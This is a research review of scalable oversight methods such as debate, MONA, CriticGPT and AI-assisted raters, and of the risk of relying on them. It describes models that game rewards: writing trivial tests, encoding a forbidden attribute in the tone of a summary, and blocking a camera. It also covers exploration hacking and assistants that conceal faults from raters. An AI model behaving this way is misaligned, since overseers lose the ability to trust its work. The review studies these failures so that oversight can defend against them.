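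Engels and colleagues calculated these figures from curves fitted to results from many pairs of models, rather than by counting games between models 400 points apart. They also assumed the best available use of nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Smaller gaps between models make each stage easier, but every stage has to succeed. With five independent stages and a 90% chance of success at each, the chain would succeed about 59% of the time.

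The curves give more reason for hope. In debate, judges improved as their general ability rose, while stronger debaters were hardly any better at misleading them. This pattern held on three of the four sets of questions, and on the fourth neither side improved much. If it also held for trained debaters, better judges could stay reliable against more persuasive opponents. In Backdoor Code, by contrast, attackers gained more from general ability than overseers did. But their advantage came from writing backdoors that worked, and working backdoors from stronger models were no harder to detect.

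The games were simple, and the players were models from 2025 and earlier acting on instructions. A model that had learned to deceive during training might behave differently, so the percentages are a poor forecast of how a laboratory's oversight would perform. But they show that the size of the gap alone can't predict success, because the same gap had different effects in different games.

Weak-to-strong supervision has produced similarly mixed results. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2. With an added technique that encouraged GPT-4 to favor its own confident answers over the labels, it performed close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks, much better than its supervisor but below its own full ability. The approach recovered less of GPT-4's full ability when the task was to predict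 which chatbot answer people would prefer, the task most like RLHF.

Burns and colleagues introduced performance gap recovered, the score that Anthropic's automated researchers later tried to raise. It measures how much of the performance gap between a weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct labels a method closes. At the same score, a wider gap means more errors. If a method scores 0.8 and the gap is 10 percentage points, the strong model falls 2 points short of what it could achieve with correct labels. If the gap is 40 points, it falls 8 points short. A constant score would therefore not mean that oversight was keeping up.

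Small models are also an imperfect stand-in for human supervisors. Burns and colleagues warned that future models might imitate human errors more easily than GPT-4 imitated a small model's errors, because models learn from so much human writing. Methods may not transfer between tasks either. In Anthropic's 2026 experiments, its agents' best method did much less well on coding than on the task they had developed it for.

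### Tasks that don't break into clean steps

Most of these results concern questions with a single correct answer, but the insurance argument depends more on fuzzy tasks. Leike's team at Anthropic made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025. That is evidence against the idea that existing methods only need to be applied, though it comes from one laboratory.

Bowkis and colleagues give a more general explanation. Debate and related methods break a hard question into smaller ones, but in safety research some of the smaller questions are themselves hard to judge. For example, experts could disagree about how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model reveals about whether a new model is scheming, so there may be no final step a judge can simply check. Breaking up the question would still help if each part were easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often this is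 true in alignment research.

Combining the answers is also difficult. In the addition example, one false step refutes Alice's total. A safety assessment has no such simple rule, because several pieces of evidence may be wrong for the same reason. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing protocols don't handle this properly, so a judge could get every small question right and still be badly overconfident.

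Researchers also cannot solve the problem by listing which papers share an assumption, because some dependencies appear only when several papers are taken together, even though no two of them seem related. Dependencies can change suddenly, too. If a new model learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that had assumed this was impossible could become unreliable at once. Asking an AI agent to select the few most important papers would make the evidence easier to combine, but people would then have to trust the agent's selection.

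Prover-estimator debate partly solves this problem, because the estimator can say how likely different claims are to be false together. But it still requires each claim to have a definite answer, and it needs so much computation because it considers all the combinations. Bowkis and colleagues suggest instead that an AI agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people could check. Researchers would score these studies by how well another agent could use them to predict the original findings. This would leave fewer pieces of evidence to combine, but a good score would show only that the new studies captured the old conclusions, including any that were wrong.

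### How strong a model do the methods need to handle?

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thinks scalable oversight is a good research direction and is reasonably optimistic that it can help people oversee AI systems somewhat smarter than themselves. But he doubts that debate and iterated amplification would work on arbitrarily powerful models. He recommends designing them for systems with roughly human or somewhat superhuman general ability, even if those systems far surpass people in particular fields.

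The evidence fits this view fairly well. A human judge still has to understand the final point in dispute, and the effort needed to deal with obfuscated arguments can rise steeply. Engels and colleagues also estimated that success would generally fall as the capability gap widened. This doesn't rule out a better protocol that goes further. In reply to Greenblatt, another researcher thought something like debate could plausibly work at any level of ability, though probably not without substantial new ideas. For very strong models, the researcher saw more promise in methods that try to draw out what a model itself knows, since these depend less on help from weaker systems.

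The insurance argument may only require oversight methods to work over a limited range of model capability. One defender of debate research said the goal was usually to supervise AI systems until they made human researchers obsolete, which would happen well before superintelligence. After that, trustworthy AI systems could take over the judging. Cotton-Barratt's view of the safety tax supports this goal. He expects safety to demand the most effort for systems mildly to moderately more capable than people, so methods that work only in that range would cover the period when laboratories needed them most.

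Before letting AI systems supervise their successors, people would need to know that those systems were trustworthy and good at safety research. This is difficult because it requires a fuzzy judgement, the kind for which current methods are weakest. A debate protocol that could reliably check a somewhat superhuman model's code might still not show whether the model was ready to replace its human judges.

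Greenblatt wants researchers to test oversight methods against models that actively try to defeat them. Most of the experiments described here used a milder test, in which models argued for assigned answers or played assigned roles. If a method survived deliberate subversion, that would be better evidence that it would work on stronger models, since it would not depend on their cooperation.

### Which results will still be useful?

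A correct theorem stays correct however capable models become, but its assumptions may no longer describe them. For example, the limit on how much a judge needs to read will still hold in 2030 if the judge and debaters behave as the theorem requires. Researchers also need time to check these theorems. An early version of the prover-estimator paper had an error in its main theorem because of how it defined stability. Three researchers who later joined as co-authors found the error and corrected the definition, and the revised paper appeared in July 2026.

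Knowledge of how methods fail should also last. Obfuscated arguments arise because some problems are hard to solve, so they are unlikely to disappear as models improve. Barnes described them in 2020. The doubly-efficient protocol of 2023 avoided them, but only by making debaters write out the whole argument. A 2025 protocol was designed to limit them while still letting debaters focus on one dispute. A laboratory that started work on debate after its raters had failed could save years by knowing about the problem in advance. It would also know not to rely on a single persuasive consultant, because Kenton and colleagues found that judges believed a consultant as readily when it was wrong as when it was right.

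Measured accuracies are much less likely to carry over. They depend on the questions, the judge and the debaters, and they differed noticeably even between the two main debate studies of 2024. Prompts are probably the least durable. Kenton and colleagues tried longer debates, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning, and found that they made little difference even to the models of the time. A laboratory would have to measure accuracy again with its own models and people, on questions hard enough to leave a gap between the two. Researchers can prepare those questions in advance but will have to replace them as models learn to answer them.

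## Can a method nobody has used in production be put to use quickly?

A laboratory can put an untried oversight method to use quickly if the method fits the training process it already runs, as Constitutional AI did. AI critics that assist raters nearly meet this condition. Debate does not, because it needs a different kind of training, practised judges, and test questions on the tasks where raters are failing. MONA falls in between, because its algorithm is simple but somebody has to work out how an overseer should supply the approval it depends on.

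### What counts as use?

Bodkin and colleagues claimed in one sentence of an October 2026 literature review that these methods have no documented production use. Whether the claim is right depends on what counts as use.

In the strictest sense, a laboratory uses debate in production if it trains a production model on the verdicts of debates. OpenAI and Google DeepMind's publications about helping raters describe experiments and plans, which is consistent with the claim that no laboratory has done this. The closest thing to debate in production may be at Scale AI, a company that sells training data. Its *Building autoraters for expert level reasoning data* describes using debate between models to check experts' answers to reasoning problems. The company reports that debate can catch 82% of the incorrect answers in its most advanced dataset, compared with 23% for a single model. These are Scale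 AI's own figures, and the debates check training data instead of training a model directly.

In the loosest sense, any AI system that grades another's answers counts as scalable oversight, and laboratories have used AI graders for years. But an AI grader does not by itself help people judge work they couldn't judge before. Google DeepMind's *Human-AI Complementarity* notes that people still evaluate the AI raters, so a grader can be trusted only as far as those people can check it.

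AI critics fall between the two. They point out possible errors to a person, who then decides. OpenAI has documented plans to use critics in training and has reported using them in code review. Use in training matters most for the insurance argument, because a reserve method is meant to replace a training signal that has become unreliable.

### How MONA works

MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Farquhar and colleagues designed it for tasks that take several steps. In ordinary reinforcement learning, training reinforces a step according to everything that follows from it:

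reward for this step + expected rewards for all later steps

MONA replaces the later rewards with a judgement:

reward for this step + the overseer's approval of this step

To give approval, the overseer estimates how much the step will help with the rest of the task, without seeing how the task turned out. A model can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that look useful to the overseer.

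MONA removes the incentive for multi-step reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score through two or more steps that work only in combination. Suppose a model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. A rater gives any correct set of tests 0.9, whether thorough or trivial. The program scores 0.5 against thorough tests and 1.0 against trivial ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning optimizes the total score, which is 1.4 with thorough tests and 1.9 with trivial ones, so it trains the model to write trivial tests. MONA optimizes the test-writing step only for that step's own score, which is 0.9 either way, so it doesn't favor trivial tests.

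MONA does not prevent reward hacks that take a single step. For example, a model trained with MONA could still write a program that recognises each test and prints the expected answer. Somebody still has to judge individual steps correctly, so Farquhar and colleagues recommend combining MONA with scalable oversight.

They tested it in three simple settings:

- In the coding task described above, ordinary training produced correct but overly simple tests. The model's measured score was high, but its programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had kept back. With MONA the measured score was lower and the programs were better.
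- In a loan task, a model rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality and then decided from the rewritten text. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly. Under ordinary training the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summary, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA it did about as well as possible without using nationality.
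- In a small grid world, a program had to push one block into a hole while a camera watched. Programs that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera and push in two blocks for a double reward. With MONA the program pushed in one.

The first two settings used Gemini 1.5 Flash and had only two steps. The coding model also started with an instruction to write bad programs, because without it the model was too good at the task to show improvement.

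The experiments do not show how much MONA's drawbacks would matter on realistic work. MONA will nearly always earn less of the reward that developers measure than ordinary training, which optimizes that reward directly. This did no harm in the coding task, where the measured reward was misleading, but it would matter wherever a model could have found an excellent strategy that no overseer could foresee, as AlphaGo did against Lee Sedol. When the researchers added noise to the approval in the grid world, the program also had to plan further ahead to do the task well. Some planning distances still gave good results without the hack, but a developer would have to find them.

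### Would a first attempt go badly?

In the February 2025 exchange, Rohin Shah said a lab could use MONA in production almost immediately, because his team had found it about as hard to run as ordinary reinforcement learning. His warning about first attempts made without practice applied mainly to the approvals, which overseers have to learn to give.

In one of the loan experiments, a reasonable design choice brought the hack back. The researchers gave a rewritten application to a fixed copy of the model and used the copy's loan decision as the approval, instead of asking a rater whether the application looked good. The model learned to influence the copy through the tone of its summary. An engineer in a hurry could easily pick this design, because it runs automatically and seems better informed than a rater's guess.

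Farquhar and colleagues rank six ways of producing approval by how safe they are. In the safest, the overseer approves a step only if it would help them finish the task themselves. In the second safest, which Farquhar and colleagues expect to be right in many cases, the overseer predicts how useful a step will be if the model carries on from it. In the least safe, the overseer scores a step after seeing what happens, which is ordinary reinforcement learning. The paper leaves comparing the six on realistic tasks to later work.

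Roger answered that engineers would do better to design feedback for their own task than to study toy results. Shah partly agreed, since he saw little benefit in more work on the code that turns rewards into training updates.

The loan result only modestly supports Shah, because a laboratory could learn that lesson by reading a page of the paper. Neither reading nor experiments on toy problems can give it overseers who are good at judging the steps of a long, real task. Shah is probably right that practice would help, and Roger is probably right that it has to be practice on the laboratory's own work. Having only toy results in reserve would save much less time.

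Practice could also show whether the method's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. In Shah's example of the coding model that leaves out error-checking, a laboratory could train a second model with MONA and count how often each model's code later caused bugs. The comparison would work even if nobody knew what the first model was doing wrong, but the laboratory would have to wait for the bugs to appear.

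### OpenAI's CriticGPT

OpenAI came close to adding an oversight method to its RLHF process in 2024. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4, to point out errors in code that ChatGPT had written. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into the code and describe each one as if they had found it in review. Contractors then rated critiques of the altered code, and the researchers trained the critic on those ratings much as OpenAI had trained ChatGPT. Critics trained without the inserted bugs did far worse.

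Contractors preferred the models' critiques of code with inserted bugs to human ones more than 80% of the time, and the models caught many more of the bugs than the human reviewers did. The reviewers came from the pool that rated ChatGPT's answers. They had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about fifty minutes on each task.

The result for naturally occurring bugs is less clear. According to the paper's abstract, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, but OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports 63% as the preference for CriticGPT's critiques over ChatGPT's.

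Contractors who worked with CriticGPT wrote more thorough critiques than contractors working alone, but no more thorough than CriticGPT's own. The assisted contractors did report fewer nonexistent bugs than CriticGPT, though contractors working alone reported the fewest.

McAleese and colleagues also ran a version of the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called flawless, most of which were not code. Contractors substantially lowered the ratings of 24% of the answers they rechecked after the critic flagged a problem. Without the critic, a second contractor did so for only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison favours the critic because it chose which answers were rechecked in the first group. Still, the results show that faulty answers were getting past the raters of a commercial product in 2024.

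The researchers did not test whether better labels produced a better model, because they considered it too expensive to collect data and train both with and without the critic. They warned that a critic might remove some human biases and introduce others, and that consistent new errors could make training worse.

OpenAI said in June 2024 that it was "beginning the work" of giving its raters models like CriticGPT. It does not appear to have said publicly whether it finished. It has documented a related tool for its own programmers, an automated code reviewer. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) presents automated code review as a way to check AI-written code when there is too much for people to review thoroughly. Maja Trębacz, who had also worked on CriticGPT, reported in a talk with the same title (2025) that the reviewer covered all of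 OpenAI's internal pull requests and that over 80% of developers' reactions were positive.

Trębacz calls this "scalable oversight in practice", which is fair if the term covers checking finished work. The talk came about seventeen months after the CriticGPT paper, so a laboratory can turn research on AI critics into an everyday tool fairly quickly when it has a commercial reason to. But positive reactions are weak evidence that the reviewer catches the important faults. The reviewer and the code writer are also the same underlying model, so they may miss the same faults. Trębacz warns that developers could rely on the reviewer too much and that models could learn to game it.

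Her experience supports Shah's point about practice. The reviewer did much better when it had access to the whole codebase, not just the proposed change, and daily use exposed complications that fixed benchmarks had missed.

### Google DeepMind's fact-checking assistant

Google DeepMind's work on rater assistance gives the clearest account of when people and AI systems do better together. The task was to judge whether each of 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to users was accurate, and careful human raters had already supplied the correct labels. The AI rater searched the web, quoted evidence, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict with a confidence level.

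| Who rated the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One person, without help | 75.1% |
| The majority of several people, without help | 80.6% |
| The AI rater alone | 87.7% |
| The AI rater, with people rating the sentences it was unsure about | 89.3% |
| The same, with people also seeing the AI's evidence | 91.3% |

The improvement came from dividing the work between people and the AI, with people rating only the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. On those sentences, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, and the majority vote of unaided raters was right 71.3% of the time. When people rated every sentence, they were no more accurate than the AI alone, even with its help.

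The kind of help also mattered. When raters saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they did better on sentences it had judged correctly and worse on those it had got wrong, so they gained little overall. Search results and quotations without a verdict helped on the sentences the AI had judged correctly and did no measurable harm on the others. A debate format, with one report arguing that the sentence was accurate and another that it was not, did not help. This was a weak test of debate, because nobody had trained the model to argue both sides and raters had twice as much text to read as with any other format.

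After more practice, raters reached 82.7% accuracy on the full set without assistance, and showing them evidence no longer helped significantly. Showing them the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. Dividing the work still helped, raising accuracy to 90.3% with unassisted raters. Some of the earlier gain from showing evidence may also have come from practice, since raters from previous rounds could take part. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences on which they reported accuracy, so the method might do slightly less well on new ones.

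The project gives a rough idea of how long such work takes. *Scalable Oversight* (Bridgers, 2024) described an assistant that Bridgers's team had already built and was testing in July 2024, but the team had no results to share. The project's paper appeared in October 2025. Learning how to use a fairly simple tool on one task therefore took at least fifteen months, and by the end the best design had changed because the raters had improved.

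### What would a laboratory need to have ready?

These trials suggest seven things that a laboratory needs before it can switch to a reserve method. Debate has some of them.

| What the laboratory needs | Where debate stands |
|---|---|
| A written protocol | Several exist, with proofs for idealised players, but they handle overlapping evidence poorly |
| A reward design | The judge's verdict can serve as the reward, but nobody has shown that training on it reliably makes frontier models honest |
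| Trained judges | Experiments have mostly used language models or people recruited for a short time |
| Test data with known answers | Available for reading, mathematics and exam questions, but scarce for hard fuzzy tasks |
| Training infrastructure | Researchers have trained debaters, but there is no documented production system |
| A measured alignment tax | No known figure for a frontier model |
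| A rule for when to switch on | None known |

The protocol is the most developed part of the method and the easiest to keep ready, because it can be written down. Judges are harder to keep ready. Google DeepMind's raters improved by more than seven percentage points between rounds, and the assistance that suited them as beginners did not suit them later. A laboratory that designs its debates for inexperienced judges might have to redesign them once those judges have practised.

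Test data takes time to build. CriticGPT's method of inserting errors could supply some of this data for debate, if people can write errors that are subtle but certain to be wrong. Such errors are easier to write in code than in a judgement about which research to fund. In OpenAI's data, inserted errors tended to be more serious than natural ones and harder for people to spot. Google DeepMind's researchers also expect reliable expert labels to become harder to collect as models improve.

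Critics are readier for production than debate, largely because they can use existing infrastructure. CriticGPT reused OpenAI's raters, data and training steps, so adding it to the labelling process would have changed little besides what raters saw. In debate, two models learn by competing, and each one's best strategy changes as the other improves, which makes the training harder to refine.

The alignment tax of debate would include the computing power for the arguments, the judges' time and any correct answers the protocol rejected. OpenAI had an estimate of what its expanded monitoring cost in 2026. Without a similar estimate for debate, a laboratory's leaders would have to decide during an emergency whether to use it, without knowing how large the tax would be.

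Farquhar and colleagues give a partial rule for when to start using MONA. They advise developers to try more monitoring first, and to consider MONA once they have to assume that they will miss important reward hacks or be unable to fix them, especially if models seem capable of copying themselves. MONA might be justified sooner for a safety property where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable. Training against a weak monitor is risky in that case because it can leave behind the problems that are hardest to detect.

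These conditions still leave a lot to judgement. A more definite rule might require a laboratory to start using debate for a type of task when raters catch less than a set percentage of planted errors.

### Safety cases as a source of demand

Laboratories would have more reason to prepare these things if they had to show that their training was safe. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It breaks that claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. The UK AI Security Institute sketched one in 2025 for a model trained through debate. Pfau (2025), in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, explains what it would have to establish:

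1. The debaters are honest at equilibrium, the point at which neither can do better by changing its strategy.
2. Training has brought the models to that point. A model could prevent this by "exploration hacking", which means avoiding some kinds of behaviour during training so that training can't reinforce them.
3. The model stays safe over many uses. Each piece of research advice could be reasonable while the advice as a whole steered people away from an important line of work.

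The first claim has the most support, because proofs of this kind exist for prover-estimator debate under certain assumptions. Pfau says the theory needed to rule out exploration hacking is still "pretty far" off. Existing proofs that training will reach the best solution apply to much simpler problems than training a language model.

One idea for the third claim is to make a model choose almost at random among equally good answers, which would leave it little room to pursue a hidden aim. Doing this fully is impractical when the answers are in ordinary language or code, so the institute was looking for an approximation. Pfau expects the second and third problems to arise for other oversight methods too, so progress on them would be useful even if laboratories never used debate.

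In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases before frontier training runs. Under such a rule, a developer would have to explain in advance why its training signal was reliable, which could create demand for oversight methods before raters visibly failed. But the developer would have to rely on results from earlier models, because there would be no evidence yet that the new model's training had gone well.

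A developer might also base its safety case on other safeguards, such as AI control, which is meant to keep a model from doing harm even if it is trying to get around its restrictions. Bodkin and colleagues report that developers are already applying control techniques to running agents, though nobody has yet demonstrated a full safety case based on them. If regulators asked only whether a model's actions were contained, developers would have little new reason to prepare debate. They would have more reason if regulators also asked how they knew that their raters had rewarded the right answers.

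## Can having methods in reserve make things worse?

Having oversight methods in reserve could make AI development more dangerous if laboratories trusted the methods too much, or if the methods helped them build stronger models sooner. Nobody has measured either effect for scalable oversight. The concerns are based on economic models, behaviour in other fields and arguments between researchers.

### Would laboratories take more risks?

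People sometimes respond to a safety improvement by behaving more dangerously, which offsets some of the benefit and is usually called risk compensation. *Notes on risk compensation* (trammell, 2024) cites an early example, Peltzman's 1975 finding that drivers largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. Similarly, a laboratory that would have slowed down when its raters began to struggle might keep going if it believed debate was ready to replace them.

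In trammell's simplest model, a single laboratory decides how capable to make its AI. It tries to maximise:

(C + k) × e^(−C/S)

C is the AI's capability and S is the amount of safety work available. The first factor is what the laboratory gains if there is no catastrophe, and k is how much it prefers a world without advanced AI to a catastrophe. The second factor is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe, which falls with capability and rises with safety work. The laboratory's best choice is C = S − k, or no AI at all if S is smaller than k. The table shows the results when k is 1.

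| Safety work (S) | Capability the laboratory chooses (C) | Chance of avoiding a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% |
| 8 | 7 | 42% |

More safety work makes a catastrophe more likely here because the laboratory always has more to gain from greater capability. If C could not exceed 3, raising S from 4 to 8 would increase the chance of avoiding a catastrophe from 47% to 69%. Safety work may have had both effects in aviation. The first aeroplanes were so dangerous that hardly anyone would fly, so early safety improvements probably led to more crashes in total. Later improvements made each flight much safer, because reckless flying offered passengers little extra benefit.

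trammell expects compensation to be only partial in most real cases and takes no view on its size in AI. One reader pointed out that it requires laboratories to be holding back for the sake of safety, and doubted that they were. trammell agreed that there was little restraint in 2024 but thought this could change. By late 2026 it had changed somewhat, since OpenAI and Anthropic had both delayed training over safety, and OpenAI had restarted after strengthening its security. Safeguards can therefore affect when a laboratory goes ahead, though nobody knows whether an unused method such as debate has the same effect.

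Compensation does the most damage when a safety measure is weaker than it seems. Suppose that S is 2 in Trammell's model, but developers wrongly believe that a reserve method has doubled it to 4. They therefore choose a capability of 3, which gives a 22% chance of avoiding a catastrophe. The chance would have been 47% if the method had worked and 61% if nobody had invented it.

### The dispute over debate research

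Joe Collman raised a similar objection to debate (*All of Joe Collman's Comments + Replies*) in a thread under Kenton, Siegel and colleagues' *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), the Google DeepMind study of debate with weaker models as judges. He expected that before such research produced an approach that worked, it would produce one that many people thought was working but that failed catastrophically. He guessed that the research did more harm than good.

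Collman thought the risk was highest when people believed they understood more than they did. He was less worried about researchers as cautious as Rohin Shah, one of the paper's eleven authors, than about slightly overconfident people in laboratories and governments. Officials who saw several safety teams working on debate might conclude that experts considered it adequate, when the researchers merely thought nothing stronger would be adopted.

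Shah replied that the same argument would count against safety work in other fields, where people have mostly ignored risk compensation and still reduced risk. He doubted, for instance, that anyone had spent long thinking about it before putting seat belts in cars. Collman accepted this record but thought AI was different, because developers can build a model without understanding it and might not survive their first serious mistake to learn from it.

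Shah also distinguished risk compensation from opportunity cost, in which a weak safety measure reduces the will to adopt a stronger one. He thought neither effect was large enough to change which research was worth doing. If all work on building safe AI stopped, he expected the world to develop AI capabilities nearly as fast. Collman agreed that the most reckless developers would ignore the risk, but said he was thinking of more careful decision-makers, whose choices would matter if countries managed to coordinate.

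They disagreed most about how much technical work can achieve by itself. Shah conceded that debate research would look harmful to someone who thought that, whatever technical researchers did, catastrophe was almost certain without extensive coordination. He did not hold that view, and he put the chance of a complete ban on frontier AI research below 5%.

### Evidence on risk-taking

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) gives some indirect support to Shah. In the experiment, pairs of volunteers repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of one and paid more immediately, but it raised the player's chance of a setback if they won or tied the race. The maximum chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

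Players chose the unsafe option about equally often at 60% and 90% risk. They seemed to choose it more often at 10%, but the difference was not statistically significant in an analysis of later rounds. They were more likely to choose it after their opponent had done so, and also tended to choose it more when they were falling behind. If laboratories are similarly insensitive to the size of a risk, making AI safer will not make them much more reckless. But the players were volunteers in a game, and each risked only their own payoff. Their response to rivals also suggests that one overconfident laboratory could lead others to move faster.

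*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms face a common risk of disaster. The firms may race indefinitely if the risk is low, but not if it is high. An oversight method that reduced the risk could therefore make an indefinite race possible.

The fall in human code review that He and colleagues recorded may be a case of compensation within a company, if people looked less closely because they trusted the automated reviewers. But the human reviewers' heavier workload could equally explain the fall.

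Regulation could determine whether a better method leads to faster development or lower risk. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, compares a limit on the monthly risk of catastrophe with rules that fix how a laboratory divides its computing power. In his main scenario, a laboratory needs at least 17.2 months of work on safety alone to bring its final model under the limit. If safety research were twice as productive, the laboratory would need about half as long, so it could finish sooner. Under fixed shares of computing power, development dates would stay the same and the risk would fall instead. His scenario relies on a forecasting group's judgements, and he notes that nobody has measured how much risk a given amount of safety research removes.

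### Who checks the rater's assistant?

Many scalable oversight methods give raters help from an AI system, which may itself be untrustworthy. *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research* calls this a "chicken-and-egg" problem. The argument that a new model is safe relies on a safe assistant having helped supervise it, but researchers have not yet worked out how to build that assistant. Even if each safe model could help supervise the next, researchers would still have to establish the first one's safety separately.

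A weaker assistant can provide that first case if people have a reason to trust it that doesn't depend on another AI system. For example, they might be able to check its work themselves, or have good evidence that it can't deceive them. It must also be capable enough to improve their judgement of the next model. These requirements conflict, because an assistant that is easy to check may miss what a much stronger model is doing. As with nested oversight, small steps between models make this easier, but people need fresh evidence that they can trust each new model before they use it as the next assistant.

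Raters can also use an assistant they don't trust, as long as they can check what it tells them. If it reports that line 40 of a program divides by zero, the rater can look at line 40. The rater learns much less from a report of no faults, because the assistant may have missed a fault or concealed one. Tests with planted errors can show how often an assistant misses faults, but not whether it would conceal one when it could tell that nobody was testing it.

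*Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* aims to avoid deferring to the assistant by ensuring that, whenever people rely on an AI system's answer, the reasons for it ultimately rest on something a person fully understood. People would use the model to reach that understanding. This answers the circularity objection well where people can come to understand the reasons, but it is a research aim and may be hardest to achieve on fuzzy tasks.

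Debate is meant to work without a trusted assistant by giving each debater a reason to expose the other. In an online discussion, one researcher objected that making sure the debaters compete rather than cooperate is most of the original problem. Developers could give a debater tools for examining another model's internal workings, the researcher argued, but the debater would still have to be motivated to report what it found. Another researcher thought the right training could solve this problem.

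*Quick thoughts* also suggests requiring approval from both unaided and AI-assisted raters before deploying a system. Suppose unaided raters approve 20% of unsafe systems and assisted raters approve 10%. If a system needs both approvals, at most 10% of unsafe systems will pass, or 2% if the two groups' errors are independent. Even if an assistant persuaded its raters to approve everything, the unaided raters could still reject a system. The rule helps only while unaided judgement is still somewhat reliable, so it would be most useful when raters were beginning to struggle.

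### Does better feedback speed up capabilities?

Better feedback can make a model more useful as well as safer. *Quick thoughts* argues that researchers should build AI systems for simpler tasks whose results people can judge without AI help, and seek broad agreement not to build more ambitious systems, such as an AI chief executive. On that view, scalable oversight is mostly capabilities research.

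One reader replied that the danger comes from training a model competent enough to run a company, whether or not anyone gives it the job. If developers keep building larger models but can train them only on tasks with an external measure of success, the models will become better at manipulating those measures. The reader preferred limiting the building of such models to limiting the tasks people train them for. The post's author thought the two were compatible.

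Another reader noted that teaching AI to do simple tasks safely advances capabilities too, and the author largely agreed. This side effect is a poor reason to reject scalable oversight in particular if most practical safety research shares it. Researchers should ask how much safety a method adds beyond what a more capable model would have anyway. *Safetywashing* (2024) similarly proposes that developers claim a safety improvement only if safety has advanced relative to general capability. If a model trained with debate is more honest, for example, researchers should compare it with an equally capable model trained with ordinary RLHF.

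If this research unavoidably has a commercial benefit, that would also weaken the case for paying for it with charitable or public money. One reader of *Quick thoughts* expected capabilities researchers to prioritize superhuman training techniques once the problem became tractable, and wanted safety researchers to concentrate on supervision for human values. The reply to this, and to Fabien Roger's version of the argument, is that laboratories may not notice the value of catching errors that their raters miss.

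The side effect is more serious if it makes raters fall behind sooner. Suppose a method would take 30 months to finish and raters will fail in 24, so the method would be six months late. Extra research that cuts the work to 20 months would make it four months early if the date when raters fail doesn't change. If the research also speeds up capabilities so that raters fail in 18 months, the method will be two months late, which is still better than six. The research makes the delay worse only if it brings the failure forward by more than it shortens the work. Nobody has estimated either number for debate.

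If no laboratory uses debate, it can't have improved any laboratory's models through better feedback. Critics therefore can't fully maintain both that debate is useless because nobody has adopted it and that it is already accelerating AI. Ideas from the research could still spread into other training methods, but most of the acceleration would come after a laboratory started using debate. That could be a bad time for AI progress to speed up, because better feedback on fuzzy tasks might supply some of the judgement that automated capabilities research still lacks.

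### Studying how methods fail

In the online discussion of debate, the researcher who raised the problem of incentives recommended studying when debate would fail instead of working on debate itself. The researcher argued that the world would have plenty of debate schemes but few principled arguments for using them safely. The researcher also guessed that debate might become dangerous at a lower level of capability than some alternatives, but knew of no work that could settle the question.

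A defender of debate replied that debate only had to help align an AI system that could then align its successor. The critic answered that people would still need to know when debate would fail.

Collman made a related criticism of how researchers test their methods. If they repeatedly adjust a method until it passes a set of tests, the tests stop being an independent check, because the researchers have selected a method that passes them. He wanted more effort spent on finding the most important ways that debate could fail. He thought even a failed search for a principled safety argument would be useful, because researchers would learn how much they did not understand.

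Roger countered that some research could reveal when debate would fail. He suggested training AI systems to get past safeguards and sabotage research in fields similar to alignment, then testing whether debate caught them. He expected debate to work against schemers slightly smarter than people, because training would remove any behaviour that judges found unconvincing. This assumes that the models try enough different behaviours during training. A principled argument might apply to models that nobody has built yet, but researchers can run Roger's experiments now.

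If the critics are right, a useful reserve needs more than a protocol and a record of high scores. It should also include:

- the kinds of task, judge and capability gap for which there is evidence that the method works
- examples of known failures that a laboratory can try to reproduce with its own models
- tests that nobody used while refining the method
- a rule for when to stop relying on it.

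Clear limits could also reduce risk compensation by making it harder to overestimate a method's safety. They wouldn't eliminate it, because a laboratory might still push its models up to the stated limit. Collman also worried that researchers would fix each failure without addressing its underlying cause.

However, studying how these methods fail is hard to separate from building them. Researchers found the problem of obfuscated arguments, for example, by running actual debates. If they stopped developing debate, they would have fewer chances to discover how it fails, and a laboratory whose raters were no longer reliable would still need a replacement for them.

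## How much is preparedness worth?

Developing an oversight method in advance is worthwhile if the loss it might prevent is many times larger than the cost of the research. How many times larger it must be depends on several probabilities that nobody has measured, and defensible guesses at them give anywhere from about twenty to several hundred. A funder could also wait until researchers know more about the models they will have to supervise. Whether waiting is better depends mostly on the risk that the method will be needed before it is ready.

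### The expected value of a reserve method

The value of developing a method and holding it in reserve is roughly:

V = q × w × a × (1 − j) × L − C

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| q | Chance that raters fail where it matters and nothing else suffices | 0.3 |
| w | Chance that the method works on the models of that time | 0.4 |
| a | Chance that laboratories adopt it | 0.5 |
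| j | Chance that somebody would have invented it in time anyway | 0.25 |
| L | Loss averted if the method is needed, works and is in use | L |
| C | Cost of the research | C |

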